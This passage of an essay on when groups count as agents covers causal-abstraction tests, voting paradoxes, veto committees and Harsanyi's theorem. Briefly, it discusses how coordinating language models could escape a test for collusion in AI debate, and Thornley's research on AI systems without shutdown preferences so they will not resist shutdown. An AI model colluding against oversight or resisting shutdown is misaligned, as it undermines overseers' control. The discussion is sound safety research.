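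The simple model leaves out the critic and has one agent, whose action affects the state and then the reward. The agent's utility is the reward. This agent compares 0.41 with 0.76 before the swap and 0.69 with 0.34 after it, so it makes the same choices as the pair. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the match holds for all values of the four probabilities and that the simple model is a strong abstraction. The pair adapts to changes in reward only because the actor adapts to the critic. If we change the rewards but hold the critic's predictions fixed, the actor does not respond.

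The result settles a puzzle about incentives. Kenton and colleagues discuss a diagram of the system in which only the critic is an agent. This diagram implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state, which seems wrong because the system does steer towards states with high reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested the one-agent model as an alternative, and the proof explains why that model is legitimate.

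The proof depends on how the model specifies the critic. The critic's payoff depends only on its prediction for the action the actor takes, so a critic that only had to best-respond could predict 0.41 for action 0 and zero for action 1. The actor would then choose action 0, the critic's prediction for that action would be correct, and neither could do better by changing alone. Their expected reward would stay at 0.41 when 0.76 was available. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this by defining a critic that judges both actions accurately. In practice, a critic can learn to do this only if the actor sometimes tries the action it doesn't prefer.

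### Partners with the same goal

Wanting the same thing is neither necessary nor sufficient for two agents to form one. The actor and critic form one agent although they want different things. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example of two players who want the same thing but don't form one agent. Each player chooses 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if they both choose 1, both receive 1 if they both choose 0, and otherwise both receive nothing. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1. But if each player responds to the other's choice, both choosing 0 is also an equilibrium, because either player would lose by switching alone. The detailed model has two equilibria and the simple, single-agent model has only one, so the abstraction fails.

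Under a different standard of rationality, each player chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt. Both then choose 1 and become a collective agent. So whether a group has a goal can depend on how its members reason about one another as well as on what they want. If the heads of sales and finance both cared only about profit but each waited for the other to commit money first, the company might not act as a single profit-seeker.

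Kenton and colleagues' method fails in the opposite way when agents share a goal. It assigns decisions to the same agent when they serve the same utility, so it merged a human and a robot with a common goal into one agent, which Kenton and colleagues describe as an error.

### Why rigid parts cannot form an agent

It would also be useful to know in advance that a group can't become an agent, and Proposition 16 in Jørgensen and colleagues' paper gives one set of conditions for this. A candidate is not a non-trivial agent if the simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one, the candidate's parts have independent mechanisms, and the translation doesn't merge different values of the things that influence the candidate. Mechanisms are independent if each follows the same rules whatever happens to the others.

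The proof compares any two contexts in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each results from some intervention on the detailed model. The parts follow the same rules under both interventions, so they respond to any given circumstances with the same probabilities. Since the translation hasn't merged any circumstances, the candidate in the simple model also responds with the same probabilities. It therefore behaves the same way in every context, which the definition of a non-trivial agent rules out.

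Merging different conditions in a model can make an agent seem to adapt when its rule hasn't changed. Suppose a factory always builds scooters when home demand is strong and never when only foreign demand is strong, but the model records only "strong demand". If four out of five such cases come from the home market, the factory appears to respond to strong demand 80 per cent of the time. If that share drops to one in five, the figure falls to 20 per cent, although the factory still follows the same rule.

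The proposition implies that if each ant follows a fixed rule and the model merges no circumstances, the colony is not a non-trivial agent, even though it finds the food again after someone moves it. On this view, the ants are applying an old rule to new information, as a thermostat does. Kenton and colleagues also don't count a thermostat alone as an agent, but they do count a thermostat together with the process that created it, because designers who knew that the heater worked differently would have built a different device. A modeller could also treat the scent trails as part of the colony's changeable rule, in which case the proposition would not apply.

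Modellers face a similar choice with AI systems. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results of this type might help to rule out collusion in debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. But a language model whose weights no longer change arguably has a fixed mechanism, with the conversation as its input. Under the proposition, a group of such models would then count as not colluding, however well they coordinated in conversation. To detect that kind of collusion, a modeller would have to treat what the models pick up in conversation as a change in their mechanisms.

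### Countries voting on pollution

Most groups will fit the definition only roughly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well a one-agent description works. They built on *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023), which uses causal abstraction to train simple substitutes for complicated simulations. Their own simulation has five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, from 99 in the smallest country to 412 in the largest. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen's utility is

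*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country and *Q* is the total for all five. Polluting brings benefits that eventually tail off, and the total does harm. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differ between citizens. The interventions lower individual citizens' values of *a*, as a tax or a campaign might, so that they want less pollution.

In the simple model each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form, *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*². In equilibrium its pollution is

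*q* = α/2 − δ*Q*,

where α = *A*/*B* represents its appetite for pollution and δ = *D*/*B* determines how far it cuts back when the total is higher. One observation of *q* and *Q* can't reveal both numbers, so the researchers assumed that the interventions affect only α. They usually estimated δ by changing preferences in the other countries and seeing how the country reacted. They then trained a neural network to serve as ω. Its input was the change in every citizen's preferences, and its output was a value of α for each country. It learned from 1,000 simulated interventions and faced 500 new ones in the test.

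They tried three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report their utility functions, payments give them an incentive to report truthfully, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country chooses the median of its citizens' preferred levels. Under random dictator, a randomly picked citizen decides for the country, much as in the random-ballot voting that some people propose for combining values. The baseline always predicts the pollution that would occur without intervention (on average, for random dictator). The table gives mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

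| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

With Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, an exact fit was guaranteed to exist. The sum of utility functions of the form *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*² has the same form, so each country is exactly an agent whose utility is the sum of its citizens' utilities. The error of 0.062 therefore measures only how well the network learned. The median voting result is more informative because there was no such guarantee, and the error was still small.

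However, a small error is weaker evidence of agency than it seems. For any five pollution levels and any values of δ, setting α = 2(*q* + δ*Q*) for each country makes those levels an equilibrium. A network that is free to choose α can therefore reproduce almost any pattern of pollution. A country that calculated its pollution from everyone's preferences by an arbitrary formula would also pass the test, if the network could learn the formula.

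Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found the same weakness when causal abstraction is used to explain what neural networks compute. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted translations can match any neural network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models with random, untrained weights to an algorithm for a language task. Jørgensen and colleagues put few restrictions on ω in their definition because they think further restrictions should depend on the application. One sensible restriction here would be to let each country's α depend only on its own citizens. The country's reaction to changes abroad would then have to follow from δ, as it would for an agent with stable preferences. It would also help to compare the results with those of a network that predicts pollution directly, without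 treating countries as agents, because a constant prediction is an easy baseline to beat.

Under the random dictator rule, once the draw has picked the dictators, each country does exactly what an agent with its dictator's utility function would do. The simple model still fails because it has no information about who the dictator is. It gives each country one value of α per intervention, so it can at best predict something like an average over possible dictators, and individual draws lie far from that average. The baseline has the same problem, which is why its error is almost four times as large as under the other rules. Even a perfect forecast of the average would probably have beaten the baseline only slightly. The network did worse than the baseline, perhaps because it had about 260,000 adjustable weights and only 1,000 noisy examples and so fitted the noise.

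The result is good evidence that one stable utility function predicts such a country badly from one vote to the next. It doesn't rule out a valid abstraction, because the formal definition compares probabilities, whereas the simulation scored single predictions. A model that picked each country's utility function at random, as the vote does, could in principle give the right probabilities, but it would be odd to say that a country has a goal if the goal changes with every draw.

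### What the method leaves to the modeller

Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and its results depend heavily on several assumptions. They fixed the form of the countries' utility in advance, copying it from the citizens', so they could not have discovered that a country wanted, for example, to be cleaner than its neighbours. They also assumed that interventions affect only α, which is correct for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves but a guess for median voting. A campaign that changes some citizens more than others can change whose preference is in the middle, and the new median citizen may care more or less about total pollution, which would alter δ.

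As it stands, the framework does not meet the belief requirement, because beliefs play little part in it. Hammond and colleagues assume that all the players know the probabilities that govern the game. They note that one can relax this assumption but do not address the complications. The standard of rationality that worked for the two players with a shared payoff involves beliefs, but only about who else is an agent and what they want. Describing the heads of sales and finance, who want the same thing but disagree about the demand for scooters, would require extending the framework.

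The causal test also fails the composition requirement, because it can detect a composite agent but gives no general rule for building one. The modeller has to choose the variables, and Kenton and colleagues point out that this choice affects what counts as a decision or a payoff. She also has to propose a goal before she can test it. For the bicycle company, she would have to guess that it maximises profit, sales or the chief executive's bonus, then check which guess fits its behaviour under the interventions. In the pollution example, she can avoid guessing only with the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which adds up the citizens' utilities and so determines the country's utility function.

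## Groups that decide by majority or by veto

Most groups use simpler rules than the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which needs a detailed report from every member. They take a majority vote, or they let any member block a change. Both rules derive the group's attitudes from its members' attitudes. However, even if every member is rational, majority voting can give a group contradictory views, and a veto rule can leave it with no preference where an expected utility maximiser would have one.

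### Contradictory majorities

Legal scholars noticed the problem with majorities in courts. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) discuss a case in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. The judges disagree as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
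|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge applies the law correctly, yet the majorities hold that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it and that he isn't liable. If *p* stands for "there was a valid contract" and *q* for "the defendant broke it", the court accepts *p* and accepts *q* but rejects "*p* and *q*". This can happen because only judge 3 belongs to both the majority for *p* and the majority for *q*.

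The court could avoid the contradiction by voting only on liability, which would clear the defendant, or by voting only on the contract and the breach and then drawing the conclusion, which would make him liable. So the verdict depends on the procedure even though no judge changes an opinion. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit prefer "discursive dilemma", since it can affect any group that reasons about connected questions.

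In another of their examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition. The workers therefore accept each condition by two votes to one, although all three oppose the sacrifice.

The questions can come up at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September they vote on whether to cut spending elsewhere. Majorities may support the first two policies and oppose the third, even though each member's own choices would balance the budget. A party that wants a coherent programme has to take its earlier decisions into account when it votes on a new question.

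### Majorities that go in circles

Preferences raise a similar problem. Suppose the bicycle company can develop only one new product and its three department heads rank the options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Scooters | Cargo bikes | Children's bikes |
| Finance | Children's bikes | Scooters | Cargo bikes |
| Engineering | Cargo bikes | Children's bikes | Scooters |

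Sales and finance prefer scooters to cargo bikes, sales and engineering prefer cargo bikes to children's bikes, and finance and engineering prefer children's bikes to scooters, so the majority preference is circular. If the company paid a small fee for each change a majority wanted, it could pay three fees and end up with the product it started with.

The order of the votes also decides the result. If the heads first choose between scooters and cargo bikes and then compare the winner with children's bikes, they choose children's bikes. Whichever product is left out of the first vote wins. The French nobleman Condorcet worked out some of this logic in the eighteenth century. According to *Public Choice* (2024), a history of the economic study of politics, the economist Duncan Black was surprised to find that only Condorcet and Charles Dodgson, the Oxford logician better known as Lewis Carroll,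 had done so before him.

### Two impossibility theorems

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could turn individual rankings into a group ranking without such trouble. His theorem applies to three or more options and a finite group of two or more members. Sen (2008), in *Social choice*, lists its four conditions. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to work for any rankings the members might have. The Pareto condition requires the group to prefer whatever all its members prefer. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (distinct from the independence axiom for gambles) requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how the members rank those two. The fourth condition rules out a dictator, a member whose preferences always prevail. Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four conditions and always produce a ranking that covers every pair of options and never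 goes in a circle.

List and Pettit's theorem is about judgments, which in their sense are simple acceptances or rejections with no degrees of confidence. They assume that each member's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed. In other words, each member takes a side on every question, never accepts both a claim and its negation, and accepts whatever follows from the claims he accepts. They then ask for a rule that gives the group judgments with the same three properties, and they set three conditions:

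- Universal domain: the rule must work for any such combination of views.
- Anonymity: it must not matter which members hold which views.
- Systematicity: the group must decide every proposition in the same way, looking only at who accepts that proposition.

No rule meets all three conditions if the questions include *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and its negation. The proof for three members uses the same pattern of views as the judges'. Two accept *p*, two accept *q* and two accept "not both *p* and *q*". Anonymity means that only the number of supporters matters. Systematicity means that equal numbers must have equal effects, so the group must accept all three claims or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has not accepted "not both *p* and *q*", so by completeness it must accept "*p* and *q*". This implies *p*, which the group has rejected.

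Adding pairs of members with opposite views extends the proof to any larger odd number. With an even number, some combinations of views give "*p* and *q*" and its negation equal support, so the group must accept both or neither. The theorem therefore also covers rules other than majority rule, such as one that requires two-thirds support or one that accepts whatever a minority believes.

The two theorems resemble each other because systematicity, like Arrow's independence condition, stops the group from considering how its decisions fit together. But List and Pettit (2004) concluded that neither is a trivial corollary of the other.

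### The price of consistency

A group can escape List and Pettit's theorem only by giving up at least one of its conditions. The most common approach is to give up systematicity by treating some propositions as premises. The judges vote on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached, and liability follows from those votes under the law. The result is consistent as long as the premises are logically independent.

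This procedure has several drawbacks. The group may have to reject a conclusion that most or even all of its members support. In the pay example, the workers would have to make a sacrifice that all three oppose. Members may also disagree about what counts as a premise. One worker might start from the seriousness of the danger and the quality of the guard, while another is surer that the sacrifice is unwise and concludes that one of the conditions must not hold. The procedure can also tempt a member to misreport his view of a premise to get the conclusion he wants.

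A group could also give up anonymity by letting one person decide, either always or only when the votes conflict. List and Pettit think many corporate bodies implicitly do this through their directors, subject to an occasional shareholder revolt. But the more often one person's views become the group's, the more that person resembles Salomone-Sehr's choreographer, and the less reason we have to credit the group with views of its own.

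A group that gives up completeness can leave some questions undecided. It could accept a claim only if all its members accept it, or only if a large majority does. List showed that when a group votes on *k* questions, the claims it accepts can't contradict one another if each needs more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes. The court faces three questions, so each claim would need more than two-thirds of the votes, which for three judges means unanimity. In the example, the court would then decide nothing. A group that needs this much agreement may be unable to act.

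Contradictions also disappear if the members' views are similar enough. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (2002), List proved that majority voting avoids contradictions when an odd number of members can stand in a line such that, for every proposition, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. The majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every question, so the group is as consistent as that person. The three judges can't form such a line. Their views on the contract and the breach require judge 3 to stand in the middle, but judge 3 is the only supporter of liability, so its opponents would be on both sides. Discussion may change members' views enough to make such a line possible, but no procedure can guarantee this. Finally, a group could tolerate its contradictions, though List and Pettit doubt that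 contradictory judgments could guide action.

There are similar escapes from Arrow's theorem. Suppose the department heads give two points to a first choice, one to a second and none to a third. In the table above, every product gets three points. If the head of sales then moves children's bikes up to second place, scooters still get three points but cargo bikes get only two. The company now ranks scooters above cargo bikes, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better. A points system never produces a circular ranking, but it gives up the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

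### Buchanan's objection

All these repairs assume that the group ought to be consistent. The economist James Buchanan objected to this in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), and developed the argument with Gordon Tullock in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They hold that only individuals choose, and that a group decision is just what results when their separate choices pass through an agreed rule. Unless one thinks of society as an organism, they argue, there is no reason to expect or want the results to have any rational order, just as nobody would call a football league irrational because team A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A.

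Buchanan and Tullock accept that a social scientist can assign goals to a group and call its actions rational when they serve those goals. But they think this is useful only if the members widely share the goals and have an accepted way of settling conflicts between them, so it offers little help with politics, where people want different things. The objection has been influential, and according to The New York Review of Books, Amartya Sen spends much of *Rationality and Freedom* answering such criticisms of the idea of social choice.

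List and Pettit take the opposite view of groups with a purpose. A party, a church or a company has to justify its decisions to its members and to outsiders, so its judgments need to be consistent over time. It can organise itself to keep them consistent, which List and Pettit call "collectivising reason", but its members then lose some influence on particular questions. A group that does this can have the stable views and aims that their conditions for group agency require.

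Suppose majorities of the bicycle company's department heads want to honour its contract to supply a city with 500 scooters, agree that this requires hiring twenty engineers, and refuse to hire them. The city will sue, and the company will lose. Individual rationality isn't enough to prevent this, since the three judges all reasoned correctly and still produced a contradiction. Their case also answers a reply Buchanan could make, that each head will foresee the lawsuit and vote accordingly. The company therefore needs a procedure that prevents such contradictions, such as a rule that hiring follows automatically from signed contracts.

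The theorems partly support Buchanan, because they show that group rationality doesn't follow from individual rationality. They don't show that groups can't be rational, or that group rationality isn't worth having. An assembly that votes on unrelated questions may not need to be rational as a group, and for the same reason may have no goals of its own. For the attribution requirement, it therefore matters both whether a group votes and how it handles conflicts between its past and present decisions.

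### Committees with a veto

Under a veto rule, a group's choices can't go in a circle. Suppose the group makes a change only if at least one member gains and none loses. After any series of such changes, at least one member is better off than at the start and none is worse off, so the group can't have returned to where it began.

In John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019), a committee of two orders pizza, and either member can veto a change. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. The committee prefers either topping to plain cheese and prefers both toppings to one. But the first member will veto a change from pepperoni to mushroom, and the second will veto the reverse, so the committee keeps whichever of those two pizzas it started with.

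This is a gap in the committee's preferences, which is different from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pizzas will switch for a small bonus like an extra olive. The committee won't, because the olive doesn't make up for the loss of a member's favourite topping. Economists and philosophers call preferences with such gaps incomplete. No ordinary utility function can represent them, because a utility function always ranks one option above the other or ranks them equally.

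Wentworth argued that any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options could come from a committee of this kind. The pizza preferences require two members, and more complicated preferences may require more. He suggested that such committees might describe markets and human minds better than single utility functions do. Two markets with the same prices and total goods can respond differently to the same offer if wealth is distributed differently among their traders. Traders will not spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so a market keeps whatever distribution it has reached.

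The result doesn't show that a system with incomplete preferences contains subagents. A person who can't decide between two careers also has incomplete preferences, and these could be modeled as a committee's even if nothing in her mind resembled two members. Wentworth's argument also covers only choices without uncertainty, and he left extending it to agents with probabilities as an open problem.

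However, the veto has an advantage over majority voting as a way of building larger agents. The result of repeated majority voting depends on how the members are grouped. Suppose four of nine directors support a plan, and the nine are split into three committees of three. If two of the committees have two supporters each, the plan wins on two committees and passes. If three supporters sit on the same committee, it wins on only one and fails. Grouping doesn't affect a veto, because a committee of committees blocks a change exactly when some individual would. If we describe every agent as a veto committee, counting an individual as a committee of one, then a group and its members are also the same type of object. The disadvantage is that large committees will usually agree on very little.

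### Filling the gaps by agreement

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell credit Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, with convincing him that the members of such a committee can do better by giving up some of their vetoes in advance.

Suppose Ana and Ben form a group in which either can veto a trade, and write (3,1) for an outcome worth 3 to Ana and 1 to Ben. The group is equally likely to start with (3,1) or (1,3). If it starts with (3,1), someone will offer it (1,5) in exchange. If it starts with (1,3), the offer will be (5,1). Ana will veto the first trade because she would lose 2, and Ben will veto the second for the same reason. Each therefore expects ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. If they agree beforehand to accept either trade, each expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 5 = 3.

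The agreement fills gaps in the group's preferences. The group has no preference between (3,1) and (1,5) under the veto rule, but with the agreement it chooses (1,5), as would a single agent that maximized the sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities.

A simple agreement to accept both trades doesn't always work. If the group has a 0.8 probability of starting with (3,1), Ana expects 2.6 with the vetoes and only 1.8 with the agreement, so she will refuse it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this problem by randomising the contract. Ana and Ben could agree to always accept (5,1) but to accept (1,5) only one time in four. Ana then expects 3.0 instead of 2.6, and Ben expects 1.8 instead of 1.4.

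Their own example is another pizza order. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but if they have a mushroom pizza, John will block a change to anchovy, and if they have an anchovy pizza, David will block a change to pepperoni. As a pair, they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings, but we can't treat this as indifference. If anchovy were exactly as good as both mushroom and pepperoni, then mushroom and pepperoni would be equally good, and the pair prefers pepperoni.

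John can promise in advance to allow the change to anchovy, and David can promise to allow the change to pepperoni. If they choose the right probabilities for these promises, they can expect anchovy exactly as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, a change they both like.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is possible whenever a group prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. They show that if no such three options exist, a utility function fits the group's preferences. A group that takes every chance to improve will therefore end up acting like a single utility maximiser. They present this argument as an intuitive sketch and leave a rigorous version to others. The argument also covers only how a group ranks definite outcomes, so a further argument is needed to show that the group obeys the independence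 axiom for gambles.

### Enforcement and foresight

If the group starts with (3,1), Ana has a reason to break her agreement with Ben, because keeping her promise would leave her 2 worse off than using her veto. Ben can foresee this, so he has less reason to sign. A court could solve the problem with any penalty that leaves the person who breaks the agreement worse off by more than 2.

Repetition can also help. If they face the same situation repeatedly and one breach would end the agreement, each future round is worth 1 more to Ana with the agreement than without it. She will keep her word if she expects more than two further rounds. Buchanan and Tullock make a similar point about politics, where people with opposed interests may have nothing to trade within a single vote but can trade a vote now for one later. Sometimes neither solution is available. One commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's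 post imagined two castaways and a rescue boat with room for one. They could draw lots in advance, but the loser would have nothing more to lose by breaking the agreement.

Ana and Ben don't need an agreement in advance if utility is transferable. Ben can accept (1,5) and give Ana 3 units, leaving them with (4,2), which both prefer to (3,1). The contract matters only when such payments are impossible or too expensive.

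The argument also works only if the members know roughly which offers to expect and agree about the odds. Suppose Ana and Ben each see a 0.8 probability of being the one who starts with 3. Each then expects 2.6 from the vetoes and 1.8 from accepting both trades, and no choice of probabilities for accepting the trades will satisfy both. Wentworth and Lorell recognise this difficulty and suggest that bets or insurance between the members might solve it.

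They also point out an oddity in their own model, whose members think ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the current offer while trading. This makes sense if something outside the group, such as a designer or evolution, sets the group's preferences beforehand. That assumption may also be the best way to apply the argument to a divided mind, since no court enforces a contract between a person's wish to finish a report and her wish to go to bed.

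In ordinary groups, contracts also take time and money to write, and members may dislike the bargaining itself. A commenter also cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns bargaining between a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of a good. In general, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that they will make every trade that would benefit both, unless an outsider subsidises it. If Ana doesn't know how much Ben would gain from a trade, they may fail to agree on a contract that would help them both.

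Wentworth and Lorell challenge economists, most of whom deny that real markets act like a single utility maximiser. They argue that if this is true, traders are missing gains, and someone could get rich by arranging the contracts to capture them. Financial firms do earn money this way. But some contracts may never be arranged because they cost more to arrange than they are worth, so the fact that nobody has arranged them all is weak evidence that markets have a utility function.

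### The defence of incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a practical reason to defend gaps in preferences. He hopes to build AI systems that have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that they won't go to any trouble to prevent shutdown. His plan fails if advanced agents always fill those gaps.

In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, in which the agent looks at each trade separately and refuses it if any of its utility functions ranks the offer below what it has. He proposed a different rule, Caprice. The agent compares whole sequences of trades and rejects any sequence if another is at least as good according to all its utility functions and better according to at least one. It then picks arbitrarily from the rest. In the pizza case,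 an agent that foresaw the whole sequence would trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, without needing a contract.

Ana and Ben's group has four possible plans.

| Plan | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | 2 | 2 |
| Accept both trades | 3 | 3 |
| Accept only (1,5) | 1 | 4 |
| Accept only (5,1) | 4 | 1 |

Caprice rules out refusing both trades, because accepting both is better for Ana and for Ben. It allows any of the other three plans and doesn't rank them. So the group can avoid the waste and still have gaps in its preferences.

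Wentworth answered that agents usually don't know which trades they will be offered. When John and David must decide about anchovy, they may have no idea whether anyone will offer them pepperoni later. Thornley replied that an agent can assign probabilities to future offers and compare the resulting gambles, as in the table. An agent that doesn't foresee an offer won't know that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. This is a good reply to the claim that agents will fill their own gaps, but a designer or a training process that detects the losses could still fill the gaps for them, as Thornley accepts.

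Wentworth also noticed that in all Thornley's examples, the agent has no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences or to resist having them filled. Thornley agrees that this remains a problem for his plan, since a slight outside influence might then be enough to complete the agent's preferences.

Another commenter doubted that a Caprice agent differs in practice from a utility maximiser, since any single series of trades it makes will fit some utility function. Thornley's counterexample is an agent that swaps *A* for *B*, swaps *B* back for *A*, and then refuses to swap *A* for an improved version of *B*. An agent with complete preferences that was willing to trade both ways would value *A* and *B* equally, so it would accept the improved *B*. The commenter replied that a utility maximiser that liked *A* best might take a roundabout route to it. This is possible if the agent expected to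 get *A* back, but an observer could probably tell the two kinds of agent apart from a long record of choices in varied conditions.

Caprice works less well for groups than for individuals, because it requires the agent to stick to its plan. Once the group holds (3,1), neither keeping it nor taking (1,5) is better for both members, so a group that applied the rule again at that point could refuse the trade. It could do the same if it held (1,3), and each member would then be back to expecting 2. Thornley points out that sticking to a plan never requires an agent with incomplete preferences to act against a preference, because the plan only settles choices between options the agent doesn't rank. That is true of the group as a whole, but Ana prefers (3,1), and the trade leaves her with 2 less. Nor would Ana agree in advance to the plan that gives her 1 and Ben 4, although Caprice allows it,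 because she can expect 2 by keeping her veto. A single agent with two utility functions could choose that plan arbitrarily, but a group whose members can refuse has to find a plan that each of them will accept and keep to.

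## Giving the group a weighted sum of its members' utilities

The plan that Ana and Ben would both accept was also the one with the highest total utility. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to make adding up utilities the only rational way for a group to decide. He offered it as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare, but it covers any ranking that depends on the rankings of several individuals, so it also applies to composite agents.

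It has three premises:

- Each member is an expected utility maximiser.
- The group is an expected utility maximiser too.
- The Pareto condition holds for gambles as well as for certain outcomes.

It follows that the group's utility function must have the form

*U* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *aₙuₙ* + *b*,

where *u*₁ to *uₙ* are the members' utility functions, *a*₁ to *aₙ* are fixed weights, and *b* is a constant that makes no difference to any choice. Mongin (1994) states the theorem with a very weak Pareto condition, which only requires the group to be indifferent when all its members are. This allows negative weights, so the group could systematically want the opposite of what one member wants. If the group must also prefer whatever all its members prefer, no weight needs to be negative, though some can be zero. A still stronger condition, under which the group prefers an option that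 is better for one member and worse for none, guarantees everyone a positive weight.

The theorem also assumes that the members agree about the probabilities. If they don't, they may all want the same gamble for incompatible reasons, and the theorem no longer holds in this form.

### Why the theorem holds

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs little more than multiplication. Suppose Alice and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so we can give each of them a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. An apple has a utility of 0.6 for Alice if she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability 0.6 and otherwise a coconut. Suppose a strawberry has a utility of 0.5 for Bob in the same sense.

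The group's utilities also need a scale, so let bananas for both be worth 1 and coconuts for both be worth 0. Suppose the group values "banana for Alice, coconut for Bob" at 0.4 and the reverse at 0.6.

We can now calculate the group's utility for giving Alice an apple and Bob a coconut. Alice is indifferent between this and the gamble with a 0.6 probability of a banana, and Bob gets a coconut either way. Since both members are indifferent, the group is too, so the outcome has a utility of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. By the same reasoning, giving Alice a coconut and Bob a strawberry has a utility of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

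The last step uses two gambles on a fair coin to find *x*, the group's utility for giving Alice an apple and Bob a strawberry.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Apple for Alice, strawberry for Bob | Coconuts for both |
| Second gamble | Apple for Alice, coconut for Bob | Coconut for Alice, strawberry for Bob |

Alice has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both gambles, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Alice and Bob are therefore each indifferent between the gambles, and so is the group. The first gamble is worth ½*x* to the group and the second is worth ½ × 0.24 + ½ × 0.30, so *x* = 0.54. This is the weighted sum of Alice's 0.6 and Bob's 0.5, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

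Not everyone accepts how the proof uses the Pareto condition. In the first gamble, Alice and Bob are lucky or unlucky together, while in the second, exactly one of them gets a coconut. Someone who wants people to end up equal might prefer the first gamble, even though it gives each person the same odds as the second. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who would avoid the conclusion by applying the Pareto condition only to outcomes that are certain. Restricting the condition this way creates a problem for a theory of groups, because a group that cared enough about equal results to give up a little fruit for the first gamble would be choosing something that both its members thought worse.

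The proof also assumes that the group itself obeys the axioms of expected utility, because it treats the group's value for a gamble as an average of the values of the possible results. Most of the dispute over groups like Alice and Bob's is about this assumption, particularly the independence axiom.

### Sums of sums

A group that satisfies the theorem's premises has a utility function, just as each of its members does. We can therefore treat it as a member of a larger group and apply the theorem again, which satisfies the same-type requirement.

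Weighted sums can satisfy the composition requirement too, because the order in which we add the terms makes no difference. Suppose the bicycle company's department heads all come to believe that the probability of strong demand for scooters is 0.6. If their utilities are the same as before, entering the market is now worth 2 to the head of sales, 2 to the head of finance and −3.8 to the head of engineering. The total is 0.2, so the company enters. The total is the same whether sales and finance first form a commercial division or finance and engineering merge first.

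This works only if a division keeps its members' combined weight when it joins something larger. It would fail if a merged group's utility were the simple average of its two parts' utilities. A commercial division of sales and finance would then value entry at 2, and averaging this with engineering's −3.8 gives −0.9, so the company stays out. If finance and engineering merge first, their average is −0.9, and averaging that with sales gives 0.55, so the company enters. Under this rule, the heads of sales and finance could lose the decision just by forming a division.

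A weighted sum does badly on the conflict requirement. A reader can't tell from the company's 0.2 that one of its three department heads is strongly opposed, or that he might pad his cost estimates. A theorist can keep the members' utility functions alongside the total, but then those functions, not the total, describe the conflict.

The theorem also gives no way to tell whether a company has a goal. It describes only what the goal must look like if there is one, because it assumes that the group ranks its options as an expected utility maximiser would. Committees that decide by veto don't rank options this way, and neither do department heads when one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

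### Alice, Bob and the cake

Ngo thinks that weighted sums are too inflexible, and he illustrates this with a cake. Suppose that Alice and Bob each value cake linearly, so that half a cake is worth exactly half as much to them as a whole one. If Alice gets a share *x* and Bob gets the rest, the group's utility is

*wx* + *v*(1 − *x*),

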